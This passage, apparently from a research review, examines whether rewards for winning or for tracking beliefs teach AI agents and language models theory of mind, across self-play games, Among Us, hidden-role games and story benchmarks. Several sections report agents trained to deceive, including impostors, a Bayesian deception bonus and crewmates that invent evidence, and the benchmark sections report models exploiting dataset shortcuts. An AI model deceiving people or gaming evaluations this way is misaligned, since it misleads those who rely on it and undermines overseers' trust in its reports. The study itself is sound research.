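This experiment concerns knowledge of the opponent's strategy. The programs don't change from one match to the next, so a player that has the code gains nothing more by working out what the opponent expects it to do. Rahmani and colleagues note that opponents that adapt or hide their strategy would be much harder to reconstruct.

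Wang and Liu (2025) argue in *Observer, Not Player* that a win rate combines pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck in a single number. In their test, a language model watches two players at rock-paper-scissors instead of playing, and guesses which of 19 strategies each is using, such as always playing rock or copying the last move.

One of Wang and Liu's scores compares the chances of a win, draw or loss implied by the observing model's guess with the true chances. If one player chooses at random, all three results are equally likely whatever the other does, so the observer can score perfectly while misjudging the second player completely. Wang and Liu therefore also count how often the observer names the right strategies. This count still measures strategy identification rather than belief tracking, since a player that always plays rock has no beliefs about its opponent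 for the observer to identify.

### What self-play studies have measured

Unlike the language models above, those in *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) learned from wins and losses alone, which makes them the nearest equivalent to the poker programs that learned by self-play. One model plays both sides in noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game, and its only reward is +1, 0 or −1 at the end of each game.

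The researchers measured how often the trained models won and how well they did on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, but not whether the models tracked their opponents' beliefs. The main result was that self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction training, from 34.0 to 44.5 percent across eight reasoning tests.

The researchers came closest to studying opponent modelling when they used GPT-4.1 to sort the model's written reasoning from 290 games of Kuhn poker into recurring patterns. Late in training, the reasoning in 78 percent of the games included expected-value calculations, such as working out that a jack can't win if it calls a bet. Like the earlier calculation with the queen, these require beliefs about cards and chips.

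About 35 percent of the games, including some of the same ones, contained "pattern recognition", and the published example concerns the opponent. The model noted that the other player had held the king twice and concluded that this player "likely has strong cards or bluffs consistently". Neither half of that conclusion describes what the other player believes. The first is a mistake, because past deals don't help predict the next card, and the second is a guess about strategy.

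Liu and colleagues also compared the trained model with others by having each play Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of the games, including Truth and Deception, were not part of training. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Game | Random play | Before self-play | Instruction-tuned model, no self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 24.5 | 17.5 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| Kuhn poker | 31.3 | 21.5 | 48.5 | 53.9 |
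| Trading game | 8.2 | 15.6 | 46.2 | 33.2 |
| Truth and Deception | – | 49.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 |
| Average of all six games | – | 18.7 | 57.6 | 59.5 |

Before self-play, the model played noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker worse than random, so some of its later gains must have come from learning basic competence. A model with ordinary instruction training reached nearly the same average without self-play. Reward for winning clearly improved the first model, but other training may provide much of the same ability.

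Later self-play studies have still largely focused on performance. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) trained models on six games, including Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice, and evaluated them by win rate against four opponents. *MARSHAL* (2025) added cooperative games and reported that the skills carried over to systems in which several language models work together. *GameSmith* (2026) extends zero-sum self-play to synthesised games, which could provide some of the variety that a single game lacks.

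The most promising result for belief modelling comes from Truth and Deception, a game in which one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions to find out. Success depends on what the other player ends up believing, and the self-play model won 84 percent of the time without having trained on the game. But the instruction-tuned model already won 75.5 percent, and we can't tell from win rates whether either model tracked the other player's beliefs. To test this, researchers could ask the model at every turn what the other player believes, both before and after self-play training, and compare its answers with what that player reports.

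## Where has reward for winning fallen short, and what did rewarding beliefs add?

Reward for winning fell short most clearly in a version of Among Us, where language models trained almost only on that reward remained poor at identifying the impostor. Teaching them to name the impostor raised their win rate much more than rewarding them for changing each other's beliefs did. In other games, rewards for predicting or manipulating beliefs have brought smaller gains, and other researchers did not reproduce one of those gains when they tried the same method.

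### Naming the impostor in Among Us

Among Us is a hidden-role game. In this version, four crewmates have tasks to finish around a small grid of rooms, and one impostor tries to kill them. Players see only what happens in their own room, and a crewmate doing a task sees nothing. When someone reports a body, each surviving player speaks twice, and then everyone votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the impostor or finish their tasks. The impostor wins when only one crewmate is left.

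In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of RWKV, an open language model, to play as crewmates. The basic training gave +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus some extra reward for completing tasks. It also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, which kept discussions in English.

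The result of a game is a poor guide to whether a crewmate voted well, which makes credit assignment hard. A crewmate can name the right player and still lose, or name the wrong one and win because the others outvoted it. The researchers therefore added two more signals. Before the discussion and between messages, the game asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probabilities. The listening loss is

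$$L = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau)$$

where $q$ is a vote for the true impostor and $\tau$ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard so far. A crewmate that gives the impostor a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives it 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. This is a supervised loss, because the game supplies the correct answer. With four players alive, a single discussion provides about two dozen of these corrections, while a whole game provides only one win or loss.

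The speaking reward depends on how a message changes the other players' minds. Adding up the probability that each living crewmate $k$ gives to the true impostor produces

$$B_t = \sum_k \pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k), \qquad r_t = B_t - B_{t'}$$

where $t'$ is the time of the previous survey. If a message moves three crewmates from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the speaker earns 0.6. This is a belief reward, and the researchers trained impostors on the same quantity with its sign reversed.

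Without training, the model won fewer than 20 percent of its games, and so did a version with 7 billion parameters. Reward for winning raised the win rate substantially, but crewmates trained this way still struggled to identify the impostor. The researchers also gave the same reward to a model that had already learned to name the impostor through training on the listening loss. It quickly lost the skill and went back to voting for each player with equal probability.

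Adding the listening loss to reward for winning produced a large improvement. The speaking reward added a little more, but it had less room to help because crewmates trained to listen already tended to share their suspicions. Crewmates trained with the full method won twice as often as those rewarded only for winning.

Neither signal trained crewmates to model the impostor's beliefs. The listening loss teaches them a hidden fact, the impostor's identity, much as Ataraxos's belief network learned the identities of hidden Stratego pieces. A crewmate that saw Green walk away from the body can name Green without considering what Green thinks. The speaking reward depends on the teammates' beliefs rather than the impostor's, and the speaker never has to estimate them. Training only has to increase the frequency of messages that tended to raise $B_t$. Naming a player usually made the others more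 likely to vote for that player, so simply accusing the impostor could earn the reward.

The crewmates also learned to invent evidence. This is understandable, since the reward depends on whether listeners end up suspecting the right player, regardless of what the speaker said.

The trained crewmates held up well against impostors that trained to beat them. After several rounds of the two sides training against each other, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 percent. The impostors learned to accuse others in the crewmates' style, and players who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. An impostor could learn this from its reward without tracking what any particular crewmate believed, and the researchers did not test whether impostors tracked those beliefs.

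### Rewarding predictions of others' beliefs

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for knowing what other agents believed. In their game, a team of "good" agents and one adversary move around a flat world with two landmarks, one of which is the target. The good agents can work out which landmark is the target because they are given their distance to it, while the adversary has to guess by watching them. The team scores well if one member is close to the target and the adversary is far from it, so going straight to the target would hurt the team by helping the adversary identify it.

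Each agent's network has a layer that states the agent's own beliefs, such as which landmark is the target. A supervised loss trains this layer on the true answers. Some agents also predict what the other agents' layers contain, and their reward becomes

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{error}\big(B_i,\, b^{(i)}\big)$$

where $b^{(i)}$ is what agent $i$ believes, $B_i$ is the prediction of it, $K$ is the number of agents and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. If the adversary wrongly thinks the left-hand landmark is the target, a good agent earns more by predicting that mistake than by predicting the truth. The prediction is therefore belief modelling in the full sense, unlike the listening loss.

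The table gives the average scores of the trained agents.

| Who earned reward for predicting others' beliefs | Good agents' score | Adversary's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and no agent stated its own beliefs | 1.889 | −15.32 |
| Nobody, but all agents stated their own beliefs | 2.209 | −15.17 |
| The good agents | 2.760 | −17.78 |
| The adversary | 1.636 | −14.01 |

Giving either side the extra reward improved its results and worsened the other side's. Good agents that had the reward sometimes swapped landmarks during a game, instead of each drifting towards its own. An adversary that had it went to a landmark more quickly and decisively, instead of wandering.

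Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary. They come from one simple game and five training runs for each row. The researchers also reported each method at its best settings, which slightly favours a method with an extra setting, $\lambda$, to adjust.

An agent can earn a reward for predicting beliefs in two ways, by predicting them better or by steering the game into situations where they are easy to predict. The researchers intended both, since an agent can often learn more about others in such situations. But they reported only game scores, so we don't know how accurate the predictions became or whether accuracy improved the scores.

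### Rewarding deception

The good agents in that game might mislead the adversary as a side effect of predicting its beliefs. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, rewarded misleading actions directly. In their game, Rescue the General, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map while one red soldier tries to find and shoot him. A green soldier only harvests trees. Only red can see other players' roles, and nobody can speak, so the blue soldiers have to infer the others' roles from how they move and shoot.

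The researchers' method, Bayesian belief manipulation, estimates how much an action would reveal to an observer who applies Bayes' rule. For a player whose true role is $*$, it calculates

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_*(a \mid h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a \mid h)\,P(z)}$$

Here $\pi_z(a \mid h)$ is the probability that a player with role $z$ takes action $a$, and $P(z)$ is the probability the observer currently gives to that role. The player receives a bonus of $-\log \rho$.

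Suppose a blue soldier thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a certain player is red. In this situation, red players would shoot 60 percent of the time and others 10 percent. If the player shoots, $\rho$ is 0.6/(0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 3. The blue soldier's suspicion triples to 0.6, and the player, if red, loses 1.1 points of bonus. If the player instead walks towards the trees, which red players do 10 percent of the time and others 35 percent, $\rho$ is one third. Suspicion falls to 0.07, and a red player gains 1.1 points.

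The history $h$ in the formula is what red thinks blue thinks red has seen. Shooting at the general reveals less if blue doesn't know the general is there or that red can see him. The calculation therefore involves beliefs about beliefs, which a separate part of the network estimates. A supervised loss trains that part on the other agents' actual predictions.

After training, the researchers could discard the network's belief model, because the soldier needs only its policy to play. The belief model shaped the policy through the bonus, but the policy might be just a set of habits that usually look innocent.

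The researchers trained four groups of agents with the bonus for red and four without it. Blue gave the players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 against red agents trained with the bonus, compared with 0.707 against the others. The researchers estimated that a blue player that knew only how many players had each role would average 0.659. The deceptive agents may therefore have left blue with less accurate beliefs than if it had watched nothing, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

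The bonus helped red much less at the game. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale from −10 to 10, and the difference appeared only at the end of training. Without the bonus, red never learned to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may be less useful to red than they had expected, or that effective deception may be hard to learn.

Green did learn to hide its role with no bonus, only a reward for harvesting trees. The researchers suspect that red had started to act like green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green. So game reward alone can produce misleading behaviour if a player suffers for being recognised. But a player can mislead others without modelling their beliefs, as a hoverfly does with its stripes.

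### Letting the game decide whether to deceive

A bonus for deception always pushes in the same direction, even when a player would gain by revealing its role. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, the method from May 2026 that shapes behaviour through others' beliefs, leaves that choice to the game reward. It tracks an estimate $\mathbf{b}$ of what each observer believes about the agent's role and updates it with

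$$\mathbf{b}_{t+1} = \text{softmax}(\boldsymbol{\ell}_t + \log \mathbf{b}_t)$$

which is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form. The list $\boldsymbol{\ell}_t$ contains the log-probability of the agent's latest action under each possible role. A second network learns from game reward how valuable different sets of beliefs are to the agent. Training then shifts the policy towards actions that should lead to more valuable beliefs a few steps later. The belief updates are built-in structure, and they bring no extra reward of their own.

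The study compared this method with ordinary game reward and with Aitchison and colleagues' deception bonus. The table shows win rates in percent, with standard errors, for Rescue the General and a version of Avalon, a game in which two spies try to sabotage a team of three.

| Training | Rescue the General | Avalon |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 10.1 ± 4.2 | 34.3 ± 3.2 |
| Game reward and deception bonus | 4.7 ± 1.1 | 24.3 ± 9.8 |
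| Belief shaping, three steps ahead | 20.5 ± 13.8 | 42.3 ± 8.8 |
| Belief shaping, one step ahead, with a separate view for each observer | – | 55.7 ± 4.8 |

The deception bonus did worse than game reward alone in both games. These differences could be due to chance, but the earlier gain did not reappear. The discrepancy may be partly because Aitchison and colleagues measured red's points, which include 5 for running out the clock, so red could have gained points in their study without killing the general more often.

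The advantage for belief shaping is also within the margin of error, except in the last row, where the agent estimated separately what each observer could see. It makes sense that belief modelling would help there, since a spy wants to hide its role from its opponents and may want its partner to recognise it. However, the researchers trained all the players together, so the results may not carry over to unfamiliar opponents. Looking further ahead did not reliably help. When the agent looked five steps ahead, the win rate in Rescue the General fell to 6.6 percent, which the researchers attribute to accumulating errors in the estimated beliefs.

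### Keeping track of who knows what

In *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022) also gave agents a built-in representation, but one of what other agents know. In their game, SymmToM, three or four agents move around a grid, each starting with a few pieces of information. An agent can say one piece per turn, and only its immediate neighbours hear it. Agents earn reward for telling others something new, so they benefit from knowing what the others already know. An agent that has collected every piece can go to its base for a large reward, after which it forgets what it has learned and starts again.

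The tailored agents keep a table $K$ in which $K_{ij}$ is 1 if the agent thinks that agent $j$ knows piece $i$. They update it with

$$K_{ij}^{(t)} = \big(F_{ij} \text{ or } S_{ij} \text{ or } K_{ij}^{(t-1)}\big) \text{ and not } \big(B_j \text{ and } E_j\big)$$

Agent $j$ knows a piece if it started with the piece ($F$), has just heard it ($S$) or already knew it, unless $j$ is on its base ($B$) and entitled to use the piece ($E$). Only $S$ is uncertain, because an agent can see others meet at a distance without hearing what they say. One version assumes they said nothing, another assumes each said whatever was newest to its neighbours, and a third uses a small network to estimate the probabilities.

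On average, the best of these versions earned 42 percent more than an ordinary agent with a memory, which had to learn from reward what to remember about others. The version that learned to estimate unheard conversations brought no improvement and sometimes did much worse. The gain therefore came from rules the researchers wrote. This is evidence that keeping such a record is useful, but not that an agent learns to keep one from reward.

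The researchers also trained an agent that was told what every agent actually knew. It usually did better than the tailored agents, but when there were more pieces than agents, a handwritten routine earned 92 percent more than it did. In this routine, all the agents walk to the middle of the grid and take turns reciting the pieces they know until they have them all, which requires no model of anyone else's knowledge. Reinforcement learning had not found this plan, even with perfect information about what the other agents knew.

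The researchers also set up a situation meant to require second-order reasoning, in which one agent should predict where a second would go to find a third. Agents passed about 75 percent of the time, but the agent without memory passed 74 percent, so passing did not show that an agent kept track of what others knew.

### Winning without fooling anyone

Reward for winning can teach deception only if deception helps to win. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) examined whether deception helps players win another version of Among Us, using 8,718 games played by 21 language models with no training on the game. At every meeting, the software prompted each player before and after the discussion to estimate how likely the others were to be impostors.

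When copies of the same model played each other, every model's impostors raised the crewmates' suspicion of them, by an average of 0.5 to 16.7 percentage points depending on the model, even though the software gave them an alibi and a choice of three lies after each kill. Impostors still won about a quarter of these games.

Mirakhor then let different models play each other and compared their win-based ratings with measures of the skills each role should need. Among 20 models, the crewmate rating correlated at 0.81 with accuracy at detecting impostors. The impostor rating correlated at only 0.22 with success at lowering suspicion, and at 0.47 with a measure of survival and progress. Impostors apparently won more by killing efficiently and staying alive than by changing anyone's mind. If so, training them on wins would strengthen those habits first.

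However, the evidence against deception is weaker than it looks. With only 20 models, the true correlation could easily be zero or as high as 0.6. Suspicion can also rise even when a lie works, because discussion gives crewmates new information about the impostor and the lie may only keep their suspicion from rising further. Replaying the same meeting with the impostor staying silent could separate these effects.

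### Could better training have closed the gap?

In most of these comparisons, the agents trained with an added loss or reward received information that the others lacked. The listening loss reveals who the impostor is, and the rewards for predicting or changing beliefs use the other agents' actual beliefs during training. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from the limits of game reward and how much from ordinary weaknesses in training.

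More training of the same kind looks unpromising in Sarkar and colleagues' game, because their crewmates lost a skill they already had. But votes there affect the result enough that reward for winning should be able to reinforce that skill. Suppose one crewmate is dead and three of the four living players vote at random for someone other than themselves. If the fourth, a crewmate, switches from a wrong vote to the right one, the chance of ejecting the impostor rises by 33 percentage points.

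The penalty for drifting from the original model may have helped erase the skill. As Sarkar and colleagues write the formula, the penalty covers votes as well as speech. The original model named the impostor only 20 percent of the time, so a model that had learned to do better would have been penalized for it. Measuring drift from the model that had already learned to listen would have been a fairer test of whether reward for winning can preserve the skill.

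Better learning methods can make a large difference. Petran and Edelkamp (2027) studied two players racing to collect food on a grid partly hidden by fog in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, a conference paper released in October 2026. A separate network gave some players a map of where the opponent was probably heading. This network learned from recorded games through a supervised loss, so it predicted the opponent's goal rather than its beliefs.

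The researchers compared two ways of learning from reward. The one-step method passes information about a reward back one move at a time, and the three-step method passes it back three. The table shows the average food collected on the map with widely spread food, in thin fog, against the opponent from training. An even split would be 3.5.

| | One-step learning | Three-step learning |
|---|---|---|
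| Without the opponent model | 1.67 | 3.09 |
| With the opponent model | 3.17 | 3.50 |

Changing the learning method helped the plain player almost as much as adding the opponent model did, though the model still added 0.41 on top of the better method. The model's advantage also shrank when both players had a map of where they believed the food and the opponent to be. Averaged over the two learning methods, it fell from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog and from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog.

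Petran and Edelkamp also blanked out the predicted destinations after training. Players trained with the one-step method kept more than half of their lead, so the opponent model had helped them learn a policy that was better even without the predictions. Players trained with the three-step method lost their whole lead, which suggests that they relied on the predictions during play. However, blanking an input that a player is used to can itself disrupt its play, and each condition had only three training runs. The plain player also had no record of past observations, so some of the benefit could come from memory.

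The second project in Mirakhor's thesis offers similar evidence from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A supervised loss trained belief models to predict a player's hidden hand, and the agent practised on continuations of the game that these models generated. Agents without this practice learned more slowly but still scored 23.81 out of 25 with partners from other training runs, compared with 24.13 for agents that had it.

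Better exploration is harder to judge. In SymmToM, it might have found the handwritten routine, which usually beat the trained agents when there were more pieces than agents. In Among Us, though, exploration sometimes led crewmates to a shortcut that needed no inference. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates together, the crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent in discussions and vote out the only player who spoke, the impostor. This won nearly every game at first but would fail as soon as an impostor noticed the pattern. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so the others couldn't rely on a shared convention.

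Starting with a larger model made little difference in these experiments. Models from 169 million to 7 billion parameters named the impostor 14 to 22 percent of the time without training, and 60 to 65 percent of the time after training on the listening loss alone.

These models were all weak by current standards. In Mirakhor's version of the game, recent models won 74 percent of their games as crewmates without any training, mainly by finding the impostor and voting together. Such models already have the skill that reward for winning failed to teach RWKV, but none of these studies trained one on wins alone.

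Patil's defenders are the nearest case. They started from a more capable model, and a reward for fooling attackers was enough to improve their estimates of what the attackers knew. The games also differ in how a mistake affects reward. A defender that misjudges its attacker usually loses its own reward, while a crewmate that misjudges the impostor can still win if its teammates vote correctly. Reward for winning may therefore preserve inferences about an opponent better in a two-player game than in a team game, where teammates can make up for a missing inference.

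## Does rewarding correct answers about beliefs teach a general skill?

Rewarding correct answers about beliefs makes a language model much better at questions like those it trained on. The improvement carries over only weakly to other kinds of questions, and no published study appears to have tested whether this training helps a model play against an opponent that adapts.

In the games above and in Patil's attacker task, agents earned belief rewards while playing. Stories are an easier source of these rewards, because a program can write thousands of them and track what every character has seen. In one story from the Hi-ToM dataset, five people move a tangerine between containers and leave the room one by one. The model must then answer a fourth-order question: "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?"

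In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu and colleagues (2025) had models write out their reasoning before answering. A correct answer in the right format earned 3 points, a wrong answer −1 and a badly formatted response −3. Training compared 16 attempts at each question, much as Patil's training compared conversations. The reward didn't depend on the content of the reasoning, so a lucky guess earned as much as a well-reasoned correct answer.

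### High scores with little reasoning

Lu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions. About two-thirds were Hi-ToM questions up to the third order. The rest came from ExploreToM, a dataset introduced in *Explore Theory of Mind*, whose complicated but plausible plots were found by a search program. The researchers also trained copies of the models by supervised learning on the correct answers without any reasoning.

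The table shows accuracy in percent on fourth-order questions and on ToMi, an older set of Sally-Anne stories. Neither was part of training. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

| Model | Fourth-order, before | After RL | After supervised training | ToMi, before | After RL | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 29.4 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 | 54.1 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
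| 3 billion | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 | 47.8 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| 7 billion | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 54.7 | 74.0 | 80.9 |
| 7 billion, long-text version | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 54.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 46.2 percent on the fourth-order questions. A model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to have become nearly twice as good at reasoning about four nested beliefs.

The smaller models' responses also got shorter as their scores improved, which Lu and colleagues call "reasoning collapse". The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88 percent shorter while its score on the full Hi-ToM test rose from 40.7 to 79.2 percent. It often repeated its answer instead of giving its reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter models kept giving long responses, and the long-text version usually kept track of who had seen what.

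To test whether this reasoning was useful, the researchers gave it to GPT-4o-mini, which scored 30.5 percent on the fourth-order questions by itself. It scored 91.8 percent with the long-text model's reasoning, or 77.3 percent when they removed the final sentence, which often stated the answer. It scored only 55.8 percent with the 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning, cut in the same way.

A model that gives a short response could still have worked out the characters' beliefs internally. Supervised training did as well as reinforcement learning in most comparisons, and better at every model size on the full Hi-ToM test, so the questions don't seem to require written reasoning. Reinforcement learning's one clear advantage was that it preserved the models' mathematical ability. Supervised training reduced their scores on a mathematics test almost to zero, perhaps because the models had learned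 to answer without working anything out.

The paper's emphasis also changed. The first version was titled *ToM-RL: Reinforcement Learning Unlocks Theory of Mind in Small LLMs*, and the later title is a question about whether the tests need humanlike reasoning at all.

### How a model can exploit a dataset

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested transfer more strictly. They trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on every combination of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM (a set of conversations that people join and leave). They then tested the models on OpenToM, a dataset that was not used in training, and on a new type of FANToM question that asks for a list of everyone who knows a fact. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the eight models.

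| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Each model improved greatly on the datasets it had trained on and hardly at all on others. Across all seven training mixes, accuracy on OpenToM stayed between 56.9 and 61.8 percent. The FANToM list questions are especially informative because they use the same kind of conversation as the training questions. A model that had learned to track what each person knew should have been able to list who knew a given fact.

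The Hi-ToM results suggest that the models learned something other than how to reason about nested beliefs. Before training, accuracy fell from 65.8 percent on first-order questions to 34.2 percent on fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it rose with each order, from 73.3 to 94.2 percent. Learning to reason about nested beliefs could explain the success on fourth-order questions, which the models had not trained on, but not why they now did worst on first-order questions, which are the simplest.

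A regularity in the dataset explains this better. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cy are in a room with an apple in a box. Ann leaves, Ben moves the apple to a basket and leaves, and Cy then moves it to a drawer. Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cy thinks the apple is? The answer is the box. A model can find it by taking the first name in the question and looking up where the apple was when that person left, without considering Ben or Cy. This rule fails if the question is where Ben thinks Ann thinks the apple is. The rule gives the basket, but the correct answer is the box, because Ben knows the apple was still there when Ann left.

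*From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong and colleagues' 2026 audit of such datasets, found that this rule correctly answers 95 percent of Hi-ToM questions and 99 percent of those at the third and fourth orders, so a model that learned it would do best on the questions that look hardest. Sarangi and Salam's results show a wider gap between orders than this rule alone would produce, so their model may have learned a cruder version.

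ExploreToM's questions are also regular enough that a few simple rules, such as naming the container the story mentioned last, answer about 91 percent of them. According to Lu and colleagues, "yes" is the correct answer to 22 percent of the questions and "no" to only 4 percent, so they left yes-or-no questions out of their training.

### Training on questions without shortcuts

The audit found shortcuts in Hi-ToM, ToMi, ExploreToM and FANToM, four of the eight datasets it covered. Lu and colleagues trained and tested only on datasets from this group. Sarangi and Salam also trained on this group, but they held out OpenToM, which passed the audit. The two sets of results are compatible because a shortcut that works across similar datasets can look like a general skill until models are tested on a different kind of dataset.

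Zhong and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on OpenToM itself. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning reached 89.1 percent accuracy, compared with 83.1 for supervised training and 78.7 for reinforcement learning without reasoning. The researchers also changed single words in the stories, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the correct answer flipped. Accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the model that reasoned and by 17.1 for the supervised one, so the reasoning model relied more on the details that determined the answer.

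After training on first-order questions alone, it also did better on deeper, second-order questions, answering 74.3 percent correctly, compared with 65.3 percent for the supervised model and 45.7 percent before training.

The evidence of transfer to other datasets is weaker. Rewarding answers reached by reasoning on OpenToM raised accuracy on ExploreToM from 62.0 to 71.0 percent, but simple rules can score higher. ToMATO, a set of conversations that passed the audit, is a fairer test, and accuracy there rose only from 67.5 to 70.4 percent. Training directly on ToMATO raised it to 90.0 percent. Supervised training on OpenToM lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8 percent, a drop that the reward-based training avoided.

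The model may have made this small gain without acquiring a new ability. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* attributes the gains of models trained with checkable rewards to greater robustness rather than new ways of reasoning about minds.

### Harder stories and larger models

If easy patterns are the problem, harder stories could help. *OSCToM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a program that plans such stories, not the language model that answers questions about them. The program searches for cases where a character's own belief conflicts with the belief they attribute to someone else. For example, Anne knows the marble is in the box but thinks Sally expects it to be in the basket.

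The program builds a plot from 15 kinds of event, including lies, secret observation and double bluffs. Small classifiers then score the plot as

$$R = 0.40\,S_{\text{conflict}} + 0.30\,S_{\text{depth}} + 0.15\,S_{\text{deception}} + 0.075\,S_{\text{social}} + 0.075\,S_{\text{time}}$$

where each $S$ runs from 0 to 1. The largest weights are on conflicting beliefs and on how deeply the beliefs are nested. The last two terms measure how much the characters communicate and how many changes over time affect what they believe. The researchers generated 15,000 stories and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by supervised learning, starting with first- and second-order questions.

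The trained model scored 76.0 percent on FANToM. The paper compares this with 0.2 percent for a model trained on ExploreToM, but an ordinary Llama model of the same size scored 66.0 percent. The trained model also beat the ordinary Llama model on ToMi, 79.5 to 64.3 percent, but did slightly worse on Hi-ToM, 65.3 to 67.8 percent. Conflict-heavy stories may therefore help with some tests, though it is unclear how much the reinforcement learning contributed. The researchers tried four learning methods for the story program, and all four produced stories of almost the same difficulty, even though two earned rewards slightly below zero.

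Larger models might also learn something more general. The largest models trained this way appear to have 14 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) describes rewarding models for writing a short rule before each answer. In one story, a coworker secretly replaces the oat milk in Noor's pitcher with almond milk. A suitable rule is that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte.

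Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and four datasets, models that wrote rules averaged 74.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.0 percent for free reasoning and 66.7 percent for supervised training on answers. On Hi-ToM, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 68.0 percent when it wrote rules, compared with 55.7 percent when it reasoned freely. On OpenToM, the three methods scored within two percentage points of one another.

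The reward checked whether the rule contained the word "if", but not whether the rule was true. When the researchers gave the rules to GPT-4o-mini, rules from models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer made it less accurate, while rules from larger models usually helped. This resembles the difference in reasoning quality that Lu and colleagues found. But the training and test questions came from the same datasets, so the study can't show whether larger models transfer the skill better.

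*ZenGen* (2026) rewards the reasoning as well as the answer for some of its training tasks. This could discourage shortcuts, provided the judge can recognise sound reasoning about beliefs.

### From stories to opponents

Even a model that answered every belief question correctly might play badly, because a game requires more of it.

| | Fixed question | Opponent that adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The story, which is the same whatever the model answers | Past moves, which depend partly on the model's own choices |
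| Relevant belief | Named in the question | The player has to work out which belief matters |
| How beliefs change | Through events that the story describes | Through a learning process that the player has to infer |
| What the model produces | An answer | A move that exploits the belief |

In the hide-and-seek tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had more trouble inferring a belief from past moves than using one. Stories give little practice at this kind of inference because they usually state what each character saw. Using a belief can be difficult even within a story. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models correctly identified what a character believed but failed to predict what that character would do.

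None of the question-set studies described here tested its trained models in a game, which Zhong and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. The closest evidence comes from negotiation. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on examples written by GPT-5.2. In each example, the negotiator infers what the other side wants, chooses an action and predicts the response. The trained model earned an average score of 0.546 across four negotiation games, compared with 0.500 for a model trained on the actions alone and 0.454 before training. Instructing the original model to follow the same three steps, without training, lowered its score to 0.353.

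Practice at reasoning about the other side can improve play. But the practice examples came from the same kinds of negotiation as the test, and they concerned preferences and actions more than beliefs. The models that predicted the other side's next action more accurately also tended to negotiate better, but accuracy about its preferences had little relation to success.

Hua and colleagues also trained models on negotiation outcomes. Practice in one price-haggling game raised the score in another from 0.174 to 0.491, but practice at scheduling meetings lowered the average score in the other five games by 0.060. If skills transfer this unevenly among negotiation games, they may not transfer well from stories to hide-and-seek.

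Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on OpenToM and another on an equal amount of mathematics, then having both play against Xie and colleagues' programmed opponents. They could compare how well each copy tracks the opponents' beliefs and how often it wins.
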